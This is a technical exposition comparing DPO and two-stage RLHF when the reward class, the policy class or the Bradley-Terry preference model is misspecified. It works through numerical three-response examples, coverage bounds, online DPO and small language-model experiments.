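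|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1–3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The left side of the equation falls as t rises, so there is exactly one solution, which lies between the smallest and largest values in the last column. Negative values are in the right direction because they favour response 2. Only pair 1–3 requires a positive value, because annotators choose British spelling over the mixture 73% of the time and the model can reflect this only by raising θ, which makes American spelling less likely.

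With equal weights, t is about −0.43. At t = 0, pair 1–3 contributes 0.231 times its weight to the left side, while pairs 1–2 and 2–3 contribute −0.462 and −0.381 times theirs. So t becomes positive when pair 1–3 occurs more than about 3.65 times (0.843/0.231) as often as each of the other pairs. The policies in the next table follow from these equations at β = 1.

| Frequency of pair 1–3 relative to each other pair | t | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Expected reward |
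|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 3.65 times | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 times | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Only pair 1–3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

At a ratio of ten to one, the trained model predicts that response 1 beats response 2 in 69% of comparisons, when the true figure is 27%. It also fits the dominant pair poorly, predicting 60% for response 1 over response 3 instead of 73%. Expected reward falls from 1 to about 0.90. Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with 5, 5 and 50 comparisons and report θ = 0.40 and an expected reward of 0.895, which agrees with the calculation.

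Every label in this example is correct, and more data in the same proportions would only bring the estimate closer to 0.40. The outcome is worse than likelihood displacement, in which the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, because here the best response loses probability and an inferior one gains it. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model could not reduce expected reward below that of the reference policy, because the reference policy is in the model class.

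The forward projection of π⋆ onto this policy class is θ = −0.68 at β = 1, regardless of which pairs annotators compared. DPO's limit depends on those pairs and can be anywhere between −2 and 1.

The damage from the reversal depends on β, because θ = t/β. At β = 10, the ten-to-one data still give t = 0.40, but θ is only 0.04 and expected reward is 0.99. The reversal therefore remains where the flat approximation is accurate, but it does little harm there. At β = 0.1, θ is 4 and the probability of the best response falls to about 0.03%. Expected reward is still 0.98, because nearly all the probability goes to response 1, whose reward equals the average under the reference policy. The loss of the best response is the more serious failure, since expected reward in this example is at least 0.845 for any choice of weights and β.

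### Coverage of the response space

An older explanation of DPO's failures is that the data miss some responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee on the penalised reward. Global coverage means that, for some constant C, no policy under consideration gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference policy.

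Their counterexample has a reference policy that gives responses 1 and 2 all of its probability and response 3 none. A policy whose implicit rewards for responses 1 and 2 are both 0.1 too low still predicts the comparison between them perfectly. At β = 1, however, it gives each of them only about 90% of the correct probability and gives the other 10% to response 3, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. Gopalan and colleagues object that the argument shows only that such a policy fits the data well, and that it is unclear whether DPO would ever select it.

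Conversely, Song and colleagues prove that if coverage holds, DPO's shortfall in penalised reward is at most a constant times C times the typical error in its implicit reward gaps on pairs that the reference policy generates. In the spelling example, the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so C is 3, the lowest value possible with three responses. The reversal still happens, and Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to reach the optimal policy.

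They are right about coverage on its own, but the example does not contradict the theorem, which also requires an accurate implicit reward. No policy in the class has one. With the ten-to-one data, the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps is 1.44, and the proof bounds the shortfall by 4.3. Even the most accurate policy in the class has an error of 1, which gives a bound of 3. The true rewards span only 2, so neither bound is informative. The actual shortfall from π⋆ is about 0.46. Song and colleagues also assume that the reference policy generates the comparisons, which would have made the three pair weights equal.

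For language models, the size of C is itself a problem. If the policy class includes policies that always give the same response, C is at least the number of possible responses, or 8 × 10⁴⁶ in the earlier ten-token case. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder measure, which compares how much the model's features vary under the policy that generates the data and under the target policy. A value of 1 means that they vary at least as much under the data-generating policy in every direction. A policy that generates responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.476, 0.048 and 0.476 produces the ten-to-one data, and its coverage of π⋆ at β = 1 is about 2.2, which is good.

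Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the KL divergence between the target and any policy learned from n fixed comparisons falls no faster than coverage divided by n. DPO that collects new comparisons from the current model in each round can do much better, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per round. Both results assume that the target policy is in the model class. Kim and colleagues note that the bounds gain an additive error term without this assumption. Better coverage and more data don't remove that term, because coverage affects how fast DPO approaches its limit and has little bearing on whether the limit is a good policy.

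### How far the example generalises

DPO's limit generally depends on the weights the data give to each pair. Buja and colleagues' result on reweighted inputs implies that the limit is independent of these weights only if a single θ satisfies the first-order condition on every pair separately. At that θ, small parameter changes must have no first-order effect on the model's preference probability for any pair where that probability is wrong.

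With one parameter, reversal also requires that individual pairs be best fit by values of opposite sign, as pairs 1–2 and 1–3 are here. The earlier model, which had to give B and C the same reward, does not meet this requirement, so no set of weights makes it prefer A.

The result also depends on how the comparisons are generated. If one policy generates both responses in each pair and gives responses 1 and 3 equal probability, pair 1–3 reaches the critical frequency only when response 2 makes up less than about 12% of that policy's responses. If a uniform reference policy generated the pairs, they would have equal weights, and DPO would move in the right direction.

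At the start of DPO training, each comparison moves the parameters along the difference between the two responses' gradients, in proportion to p − ½. Shi and colleagues show that the gradient of the true objective has the same form, but with the reward gap in place of p − ½ and with pairs drawn from the current policy. For small gaps, p − ½ is close to a quarter of the gap. So when the reference policy generates the pairs and the gaps are small, DPO starts in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

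This argument gives more assurance about expected reward than about the probability of the best response. Suppose the reference policy has probabilities 0.476, 0.048 and 0.476, and generates its own comparisons. The pair weights are again ten to one, and t is again 0.40. At β = 1, expected reward rises from 0.57 to 0.64 because probability moves from the mixture to British spelling, but the probability of the best response falls from 4.8% to 2.6%. Reference policies that seldom produce the best response are presumably common, since otherwise preference fine-tuning would be less necessary.

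Identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, has the same problem. Gopalan and colleagues report that on the ten-to-one data it also moves the wrong way, to θ = 0.10 and an expected reward of 0.969. It changes direction at the same ratio as DPO, 3.65, because at t = 0 the conditions for both methods reduce to Σ w x (p − ½) = 0.

The restricted policy class causes the reversal. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses IPO when the policy can be any distribution. Its results imply that with Bradley-Terry preferences and a uniform reference policy, IPO ranks the responses correctly whatever distribution they come from, provided that every response has some chance of appearing. The weights still change how strongly the policy favours the better responses. A separate reward model with the same restriction would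 not prevent the reversal, because Shi and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same result when their reward classes are the same.

Equal weights do not always help. Shi and colleagues construct a case with the same structure, in which the model has to place response 3 halfway between the other two. Responses 1 and 2 have the same reward, and response 3 has a reward of zero. The comparisons with response 3 pull the parameter θ equally in both directions, so with equal weights DPO stays exactly at the reference policy, θ = 0, however bad response 3 is and whatever the value of β. Unequal weights would raise expected reward, since any movement away from θ = 0 makes response 3 less likely. How much penalised reward DPO loses by staying at the reference policy depends on β. It loses none if β is at least a third of the reward gap, because the reference policy is then already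 the best in the class by that measure.

Collecting new comparisons from the model as it trains also has mixed results. In the example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, repeating DPO at β = 1 on pairs from the latest policy settles at t ≈ −0.87, with an expected reward of 1.36 instead of 1.17. But Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases online DPO ends no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to the true one.

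The same kind of restriction can also help. Song and colleagues describe a model in which one response again lies halfway between two others, and annotators never see one of the outer two. (As printed, the unseen response has the lowest reward, so the example works only if the two reward weights are swapped.) If the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, comparisons of the first two responses are enough for DPO to extrapolate to the third and make it more likely. In their simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, 10,000 comparisons covered only half the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response even though it appeared in none of the comparisons. When they removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of quality. The shared features helped because the true reward was a weighted sum of them, a condition that the spelling example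 violates.

The theorem may also not apply to large models, for a different reason. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* assumes that some change in the parameters ranks every training pair correctly. This is plausible when a model has billions of parameters and annotators compare each pair only once, so that no pair has conflicting labels. No finite change in the parameters then minimises the loss. If training continues long enough, logistic regression approaches the direction that separates the pairs by the widest margin. That direction depends on which pairs are in the data, but not on how often each is repeated. Developers usually stop long before this, after one or a few passes through the data. The weighted projection is the limit as comparisons become plentiful relative to what the model can memorise. The theorem doesn't estimate how close a typical run comes to that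 limit.

Direct tests on language models are small. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on prompts from a safety dataset and used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF with access to the true reward outperformed online DPO across three random seeds, as their theory predicts. But they did not vary the pair weights, so the experiment does not show whether reweighting the comparisons can reverse a language model's preferences as it does in the three-response example.

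## Reinforcement learning on a reward model, and how its limit compares

Two-stage RLHF uses the annotators' comparisons only to fit the reward model. In the second stage, the policy generates new responses and the reward model scores them, so the pair weights can affect the result only through errors in the reward model. Even with an exact reward, the limit is only the policy in the class nearest to the intended one, and nearness is measured differently than in DPO.

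### The projection that reinforcement learning computes

A policy's penalised reward equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆), so maximising it over any policy class gives the reverse KL projection of the intended policy π⋆ onto that class. With many prompts, training minimises the divergence averaged over prompts. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove the projection result for policies that generate text token by token, with the divergence taken between distributions over whole responses. They describe two-stage RLHF as two projections. Maximum likelihood projects the preference data onto the reward class in forward KL, and reinforcement learning then projects the optimal policy for the fitted reward onto the policy class in reverse KL.

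At an interior optimum the derivative of the objective is zero, which gives the condition

E[∇log π_θ(y) · (r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)))] = 0, with y drawn from π_θ.

The second factor is the part of the true reward that the implicit reward does not reproduce. At the optimum, this remainder is uncorrelated with every direction in which the parameters can move the policy. The correlation is weighted by the trained policy's own probabilities, whereas DPO's condition uses the pair weights.

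Consider again the example with rewards 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy and the class π_θ ∝ (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). Let s be the feature that θ multiplies, which is 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses. The condition becomes

βθ = Cov(s, r)/Var(s),

the slope of a least-squares line that predicts reward from s, with each response weighted by its probability under π_θ. When β is large, π_θ stays close to uniform and the slope is (−1/3)/(2/3) = −0.5. At β = 1, the solution is θ ≈ −1.0. The best response then has a probability of 0.66 and the expected reward is 1.42. At β = 0.1, nearly all the probability is on response 2, so the slope depends only on responses 2 and 3, and βθ is −2.0. The direction is right in all three cases, whereas DPO's value of βθ can be anywhere between −2 and 1, depending on the pair weights.

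These figures assume that the optimiser finds the global maximum. At β = 0.1 there is another local maximum at θ ≈ 10, where the policy almost always gives response 1 and earns a reward of about 1 instead of 2. Gradient ascent from the reference policy moves away from this maximum. But if a developer first runs DPO on the ten-to-one data, which ends at θ = 4, and then runs reinforcement learning on the exact reward, gradient ascent converges to the inferior maximum.

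### The solution near the reference policy

Gopalan and colleagues derive a formula for the large-β solution in any smooth policy class. They expand the expected reward to first order in the parameter change θ − θ₀ and the KL penalty to second order. The objective is then, apart from a constant,

g·(θ − θ₀) − (β/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀF(θ − θ₀),

where g = E[r ∇log π_ref] is the gradient of expected reward at the reference policy. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π_ref times its own transpose, and it gives the KL cost of a small step in each direction. The maximum is at

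θ = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁺g,

where F⁺ is the inverse of F, or its pseudo-inverse if some directions leave the policy unchanged. This is a natural gradient step of size 1/β. An ordinary gradient step depends on how the parameters are scaled, while a natural gradient step accounts for how far each parameter moves the policy. In the example, g = −1/3 and F = 2/3, so θ = −0.5/β. At β = 10 the exact value of βθ is −0.53, so the formula is about 5% off, and at β = 1 it is off by a factor of two.

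The reward enters this formula only through g, so two reward functions lead to the same policy whenever their difference δ satisfies E[δ ∇log π_ref] = 0. Gopalan and colleagues call a set of such rewards an equivalence class. Its members differ only by a function of the prompt when the policy is tabular, but they can differ far more when the policy class is smaller. In the example, only the gap between the rewards of responses 1 and 2 matters, so the rewards (1, 2, 0), (1, 2, 5) and (−½, ½, 0) all give θ = −0.5/β. The reward of response 3 doesn't matter because a small change in θ leaves its probability unchanged to first order.

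The equivalence holds only near the reference policy. At β = 1, changing the rewards from (1, 2, 0) to (1, 2, 5) moves the optimum from θ ≈ −1.0 to θ ≈ −0.23, because a larger step in either direction would make response 3 less likely.

Gopalan and colleagues also prove that each equivalence class has one member with the smallest mean square under the reference policy, and that this member is the linearised implicit reward of the resulting policy. In this example, that member is (−½, ½, 0). Reinforcement learning discards the difference between this function and the true reward. DPO has to account for the difference because annotators compare response 3 with the others, and it can only do so by adjusting θ.

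### When DPO reaches the same policy

Near the reference policy, the condition for DPO's minimum is

Σ w Δg (σ(Δr) − σ(βΔg·(θ − θ₀))) = 0,

where Δr is the true reward gap for a pair and Δg is the difference between the two responses' gradients ∇log π_ref. For small gaps, σ(t) ≈ ½ + t/4, and the condition reduces to

Σ w Δg (Δr − βΔg·(θ − θ₀)) = 0,

which is a weighted least-squares fit to the reward gaps. Suppose also that the two responses in each pair come independently from the reference policy. The average of Δg Δr over such pairs is 2g, and the average of Δg Δgᵀ is 2F. The solution is then θ₀ + (1/β)F⁺g, the same as for reinforcement learning.

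So DPO agrees with reinforcement learning on the exact reward if β is large, the reward gaps are small, and the reference policy generates both responses independently for the same distribution of prompts. With a uniform reference policy, the three pairs have equal weights, and least squares gives (−2 + 1 − 2)/(4 + 1 + 1) = −0.5, the same as reinforcement learning. The logistic loss gives −0.43 because some gaps are as large as 2. At that gap, the straight line predicts that annotators agree 100% of the time, while the logistic curve predicts 88%. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, DPO would give −0.0499 instead of −0.0500.

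Small gaps do not help if the pair weights are wrong. On the ten-to-one data, least squares gives (−2 + 10 − 2)/(4 + 10 + 1) = +0.4, so the shape of the logistic curve does not cause the reversal. The reversal comes from response 3, because changing its reward moves θ in opposite directions through pairs 1–3 and 2–3. These effects cancel only if the two pairs are equally common, and there is no reason to expect that in public datasets, where other models generated the responses.

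### What an exact reward guarantees

Reinforcement learning on an exact reward cannot lower expected reward, because the reference policy is in the class. The reference policy also has no KL penalty, which gives a stronger inequality:

E_π[r] ≥ E_ref[r] + β KL(π‖π_ref).

If the policy moves away from the reference policy, expected reward must rise by at least the KL penalty. At β = 1 in the example, the divergence is 0.26 and expected reward rises by 0.42. This guarantee holds however small the policy class is, but only on average over prompts, so the reward for some prompts can still fall.

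With a fitted reward r̂, the inequality holds only for r̂, so the true reward r may decline if the policy moves toward responses that r̂ overrates. For example, a reward model with the same restriction as the policy class assigns rewards of 0.4, −0.4 and 0 when fitted to the ten-to-one data. Reinforcement learning on these rewards reproduces DPO's reversal, even with an unrestricted policy class. Gopalan and colleagues say that average reward can never decrease under two-stage RLHF, but this requires the first stage to learn the reward accurately, a condition they state elsewhere.

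How accurate the reward model has to be depends on which errors it makes. Near the reference policy, an error that is uncorrelated with ∇log π_ref does no harm, however large it is. Shi and colleagues obtain a related result that doesn't require large β, for reward classes no richer than the set of implicit rewards. They differentiate the final policy's penalised true reward with respect to the reward model's parameters. This gives the gradient of the squared error in reward gaps, on pairs drawn from the policy the reward model induces. Maximum likelihood instead uses pairs from the dataset and gives less weight to errors where the predicted preference probability is near 0 or 1. A reward model that predicts held-out comparisons better can therefore lead to a worse policy.

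### Four combinations of reward class and policy class

Shi and colleagues compare two-stage RLHF and DPO by the penalised true reward each achieves, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. How they compare depends on whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the intended policy π⋆.

| | Policy class contains π⋆ | Policy class excludes π⋆ |
|---|---|---|
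| Reward class contains the true reward | Both methods reach π⋆ | RLHF reaches the best policy in the class; DPO does as well or worse |
| Reward class excludes the true reward | DPO reaches π⋆; RLHF does as well or worse | Equal if the reward class matches DPO's implicit rewards; otherwise either can win |

The result in the upper right cell follows from the reverse projection. If the first stage recovers the true reward, the second stage by definition finds the best policy in the class, and DPO can at most match it. The three-response example belongs in this cell when the reward model is unrestricted.

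In the lower left cell, Shi and colleagues reuse the case of two equally good responses and a worse one, but put the halfway restriction on the reward model and let the policy be any distribution. With equal pair weights, the best fit again scores all three responses equally, so reinforcement learning returns the reference policy. DPO finds π⋆. With β = 1 and a true reward of 1 for the better responses, DPO lowers the probability of response 3 from 33% to 16%. RLHF does worse here because its reward network is smaller than its policy network, so the example is weak evidence about what happens when developers build both from the same model.

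The equality in the lower right cell holds because maximum likelihood picks the same function from the same class, and some policy in the policy class has that function as its implicit reward, so the second projection is exact. Swamy and colleagues had already proved this for a version of the problem without a reference policy, but for the version with one, they assumed that the policy class contains the optimum.

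When the classes differ and both are too small, Shi and colleagues construct examples where RLHF beats DPO and others where it loses, some of them rather artificial. In one, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly favours response 1 over the equally good response 2. RLHF still achieves a higher penalised reward than DPO, 0.729 against 0.667, because any movement away from the reference policy makes the bad response less likely. In another, a richer reward class leads RLHF to overestimate a reward gap whose true value is 1, and it ends behind DPO by only about 0.000005. This example shows that either method can do better, but not that the loss matters.

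Both methods return the best policy in the class for some reward function. For RLHF that function is the fitted reward model, and for DPO it is the implicit reward of its own solution. Shi and colleagues conclude that which method does better depends on which of the two functions is better. They also show that DPO's shortfall from π⋆ is at most the largest error in its implicit reward gaps, while RLHF's is at most the largest error in its reward model's gaps plus a term for what the policy class cannot reproduce. That term is zero if some policy in the class has the fitted reward as its implicit reward.

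### Online DPO

Online DPO generates its pairs from the current policy, so its pair weights change during training. Shi and colleagues show that this can recover some of the loss when the reward and policy classes are the same and both too small. In their example, the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, response 3 must again lie halfway between the others, and the log odds of response 1 over response 2 cannot exceed 4. Ordinary DPO with equal weights and RLHF with the matching reward class both stop at log odds of about 1.5, with a penalised reward of 15.6. Online DPO reaches the limit of 4, where the penalised reward is 20.3, the highest in the class.

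The improvement occurs because the policy generates fewer comparisons of responses 2 and 3 as response 1 becomes more common. These comparisons push the parameter in the wrong direction, since the model can favour response 2 over response 3 only by making response 1 less likely.

If responses 1 and 2 both have a reward of 12, both online and ordinary DPO stay at the reference policy. The penalised reward there is 8, but a policy that strongly favours either good response scores 9.9. Reinforcement learning on the true reward has its maximum at those policies, but by symmetry its gradient at the reference policy is also zero. However, the reference policy is a minimum of the true objective, so random noise would move reinforcement learning away from it, whereas DPO has a stable solution there.

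Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO has nearly the same gradient as the true objective when the implicit reward is close to the true reward and a sampler called PILAF chooses the pairs. PILAF chooses pairs in proportion to their probability under the current policy, divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the predicted reward gap. The division offsets the flattening of the curve at large gaps. Misspecification prevents the implicit reward from getting close to the true reward. In the example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, every policy in the class gets some gap wrong by at least 1.5, and the theorem's error term can then be about five times as large as the term it corrects.

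At β = 1, that example gives the following limits.

| Method | θ | Expected reward | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ten-to-one data | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal weights | −0.43 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Online DPO, PILAF | −0.73 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Online DPO, pairs from the current policy | −0.87 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Reinforcement learning, exact reward | −1.00 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
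| π⋆, outside the class | – | 1.58 | 1.31 |

PILAF does slightly worse here than plain sampling. Once θ is well below zero, the model overestimates how often annotators prefer response 2 to response 1. PILAF generates more of these comparisons, and they pull θ back toward zero. In the last column, the choice between the online methods and reinforcement learning matters much less than avoiding badly unbalanced data. The policy class itself accounts for the remaining 0.16.

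### Bounds with limited data

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound how far the policies learned by RLHF and DPO fall short of the maximum expected reward, including the effect of sampling error. They do not subtract the KL penalty from the reward. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the reward model is a weighted sum of d_R features, and that the logarithm of the policy is a weighted sum of d_P features, up to normalisation. When both classes contain their targets, the sampling error after n comparisons is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. Both methods also lose some reward because the KL penalty keeps their policies near the reference policy.

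RLHF can reduce that loss by making β small, but a small β increases DPO's sampling error. Choosing β of order √(d_P/n) gives DPO an error of order √(d_P/n), so the remaining difference is whether the reward or the policy needs more features. Nika and colleagues also say that RLHF has the smaller shortfall when n is less than the number of features, as is usual for language models. Both bounds are then above 1, up to constants. No policy can fall short by more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so comparing the bounds is of little use for predicting actual performance.

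For misspecified rewards, they define ε as the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward in the class. RLHF's bound then gains a term of 2ε that more data cannot remove. This follows from a standard argument. Replacing the true reward with the fitted one changes any policy's score by at most ε. The chosen policy scores highest under the fitted reward, so its true score is at most 2ε below the best policy's, with each policy's change in score contributing at most ε.

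This argument holds only if ε is the error of the reward that training finds. Maximum likelihood finds the weighted projection, which may be farther from the true reward than the best reward in the class is. In the three-response example, the best restricted reward is within 0.75 of the true one after a constant shift, but training on the ten-to-one data produces a reward that is off by 1.2.

DPO's bound has an extra term, the smaller of 2ε and a quantity of order β KL(π_θ⋆‖π⋆), where π_θ⋆ is the best fit in the policy class. Nika and colleagues conclude that lowering β as n grows can make the extra error vanish for DPO but not for RLHF. But they assume throughout that the policy class contains an optimal penalised policy, so the best fit is π⋆ itself and the KL term is zero for any β. Their result belongs in the lower left cell of the earlier table, where DPO has the advantage by assumption.

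Lowering β would not fix DPO in general either if the policy class were too small. The policy's shortfall in penalised reward is β KL(π‖π⋆), so it goes to zero only if the policy approaches the optimum. For DPO's limit on the ten-to-one data, the shortfall increases from 0.46 at β = 1 to 1.01 at β = 0.1. Nika and colleagues avoid this by requiring the divergence to stay bounded as β falls.

### Predicting future reward one token at a time

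Unlike a reward model, a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so the right choice depends on what is likely to follow. Shi and colleagues write the intended policy's next-token probabilities as

π⋆(y_t | prefix) ∝ π_ref(y_t | prefix) exp(q⋆(y_t | prefix)/β).

For the last token, q⋆ is the reward of the finished response. For every earlier token,

q⋆(y_t | prefix) = β log E[exp(q⋆(s | prefix, y_t)/β)],

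where s is the next token and the reference policy generates it. This recursion works backwards from the end of the response.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to begin its answer to a maths problem with either of two sentences, and a correct answer has a reward of 5 and a wrong answer a reward of 0. The reference policy reaches the correct answer 10% of the time from the first opening and 1% of the time from the second. At β = 1, exp(q⋆) is 0.9 + 0.1e⁵ = 15.7 for the first opening and 0.99 + 0.01e⁵ = 2.5 for the second, so the intended policy uses the first opening 86% of the time. A reward model only has to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, whereas the policy also has to encode how often the reference policy succeeds from each opening. These success rates would change with a different reference policy even if the reward stayed the same.

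This extra dependence explains why DPO needed more data in the earlier task whose reward used only k of d features. The first token's q⋆ includes the expected effect of the second token, which can involve all d features, so the policy's target is no longer sparse. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is also more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size. This is plausible, and Lin and colleagues' results on token-by-token models support it for some hard problems, but a function that is harder to learn can still lie inside the model class.

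Swamy and colleagues use the same structure to explain why reinforcement learning often beats DPO in practice, even when both start from the same network. In many problems, checking a solution is easier than producing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. They suggest that the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward function, or verifier, from limited data, so the second stage needs to consider only policies that are optimal for simple verifiers, whereas DPO searches the whole policy class. DPO writes the reward in terms of the policy, but a policy's logits already encode q⋆, so this does not avoid the harder problem of learning to produce solutions.

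To test this, they trained Pythia language models to summarise posts. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, used the same comparisons, and had one extra linear layer. The online method sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and applied DPO to the best and worst. It received no new human labels, yet GPT-4o preferred its summaries more often than those of ordinary DPO with the same number of gradient steps. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished DPO.

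Swamy and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. The advantage remained when the initial policy generated all the training responses and GPT-4o supplied the labels. Reward models whose score was a sum of token log probabilities predicted held-out preferences less accurately than those that scored whole responses. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as a full-sized one, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively easy.

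Their hypothesis also predicts that the advantage of online training disappears when generation is no harder than verification. With two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. It also did not help when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary a response reproduces in order. A model that could compute this score for a new post would have to contain the reference summary, so it could simply output it.

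These tests fit the hypothesis but do not distinguish it from misspecification. Shorter responses also make the intended policy easier to represent, so a restricted policy class would produce the two-word result as well. Swamy and colleagues say that the gap they describe should vanish with unlimited comparisons, whereas projection error would remain. When they varied the amount of preference data up to the full dataset, the gap stayed at roughly 10–12 percentage points. They interpret this as a sign that the dataset is far too small to determine the policy, but misspecification would also produce a persistent gap.

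### Experiments with restricted language models

The GPT-2 Large experiments by Shi and colleagues covered all four combinations of reward and policy class. For the restricted reward model, they trained only the last block and a linear output layer. They trained on 10,000 prompts and evaluated on 2,000. The online DPO runs used exact preference probabilities from the harmlessness model that served as the true reward, which removed label noise.

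| Reward available to RLHF | Trainable policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Full network | RLHF's advantage grew as the rewards were scaled up |
| True reward | Half the blocks frozen | RLHF did better |
| Restricted reward model | Full network | Online DPO did better |
| Restricted reward model | Half the blocks frozen | Online DPO did better |

The ordering agrees with the theory where the theory predicts one. The reinforcement learning runs minimised the squared difference between true and implicit reward gaps on pairs from the current policy, rather than using PPO, the usual algorithm. The gradient of this loss is proportional to the gradient of penalised reward. Online DPO also drew its pairs from the current policy, since PILAF is close to plain sampling at β = 0.1. In the runs with the true reward, the two methods therefore differed mainly in their loss, with reinforcement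 learning fitting reward gaps and online DPO fitting preference probabilities.

This makes the first row a useful control. In theory, both methods share the same optimum when the policy class contains π⋆, but RLHF still did better with the full network when the rewards were large. Either three rounds of training were too few for the methods to converge, or even the full network cannot represent π⋆. Either cause could also have contributed to RLHF's advantage when half the blocks were frozen.

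The runs with a restricted reward model have another confound. That model learned from a fixed set of safety comparisons, while online DPO used the harmlessness model's exact preferences on newly generated responses. RLHF therefore had older and less direct information as well as a smaller reward class. Shi and colleagues attribute RLHF's loss in the last row to a reward model that was too weak. They also note that they did little tuning of the training settings and had the resources for only small models. They tested only one restricted policy. Freezing different numbers of blocks would have tested whether projection error grows as the policy class shrinks, as it should.

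## When the preference model itself is wrong

In the worked examples so far, a single true reward explained every annotator's choices, and the errors came from a reward or policy class that was too small. But annotators can also choose in ways that no reward function can reproduce through the Bradley-Terry formula. A larger network does not help then, because the formula itself is misspecified.

### Preferences that no reward function fits

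Pukdee and colleagues require the odds of one response beating another to factor into a ratio h(x, y)/h(x, y′). For any three responses A, B and C, the log odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A must therefore sum to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls this total the cycle sum and notes that a non-zero value rules out any reward function. In the earlier example, annotators chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, so the cycle sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 1.29.

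The condition applies only to pairs that annotators might compare. A dataset with two responses per prompt contains no loops, so it cannot reveal a violation for any single prompt.

The earlier split of the DPO loss into a divergence and an entropy holds even if the choice probabilities do not come from a reward. Pukdee and colleagues use this split to prove that training converges to the Bradley-Terry preferences closest to the true ones in forward KL, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it.

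If the three pairs in the example are equally common, the fitted rewards of A, B and C are 0.42, 0 and −0.42. They predict 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C. The order is right, but the fit predicts the largest margin for A and C, the pair whose true preference is closest to even. If comparisons of A with C were rare, the predictions would approach 70%, 70% and 84%. If nearly all comparisons were of A with C, and the other two pairs were equally common, the predictions would approach 55%, 55% and 60%.

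### Annotators who differ in ways the model cannot see

Preference data probably violates the Bradley-Terry model most often because developers pool comparisons from different people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or lapses of attention. Even if each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards, the pooled choice probabilities are an average of several logistic curves, which is generally not a logistic curve.

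Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, equally common pairs and a separate, unrestricted score r̂ for each response. They prove that the fitted reward then ranks responses by Borda count, which here means the average probability that a response beats one picked uniformly at random. The term comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it.

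The proof starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to r̂(a), which must be zero at the minimum:

Σ_c [σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0,

where p(a, c) is the share of annotators who choose a over c. The sum can include c = a, since both terms are then ½. Define S(t) = Σ_c σ(t − r̂(c)). The condition becomes

S(r̂(a)) = Σ_c p(a, c),

and the right side is the Borda count of a multiplied by the number of responses. S is the same increasing function for every response, so a higher Borda count means a higher fitted reward, and vice versa.

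Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In a numerical version of this example, high-income students are 80% of users, and every user chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula using their own group's utilities.

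| | Grant information | Essay advice | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, high-income users | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility, low-income users | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average utility | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 73% | 17% |
| Fitted reward | 1.41 | 1.83 | 0 |

Grant information has the highest average utility, but users choose essay advice over it in 59% of comparisons, and the fitted reward ranks it second. No reward function fits these preferences exactly. Users choose essay advice over the off-topic answer 88% of the time. Given that 59% and 88%, an exact fit would require users to choose grant information over the off-topic answer 84% of the time, but they do so 78% of the time.

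The low-income users have little influence because each choice counts once, however much is at stake. If their utility for grant information rose from 8 to 80, its average utility across all users would rise from 2.4 to 16.8. But the share of users who choose it over essay advice would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, because nearly all low-income users already choose it.

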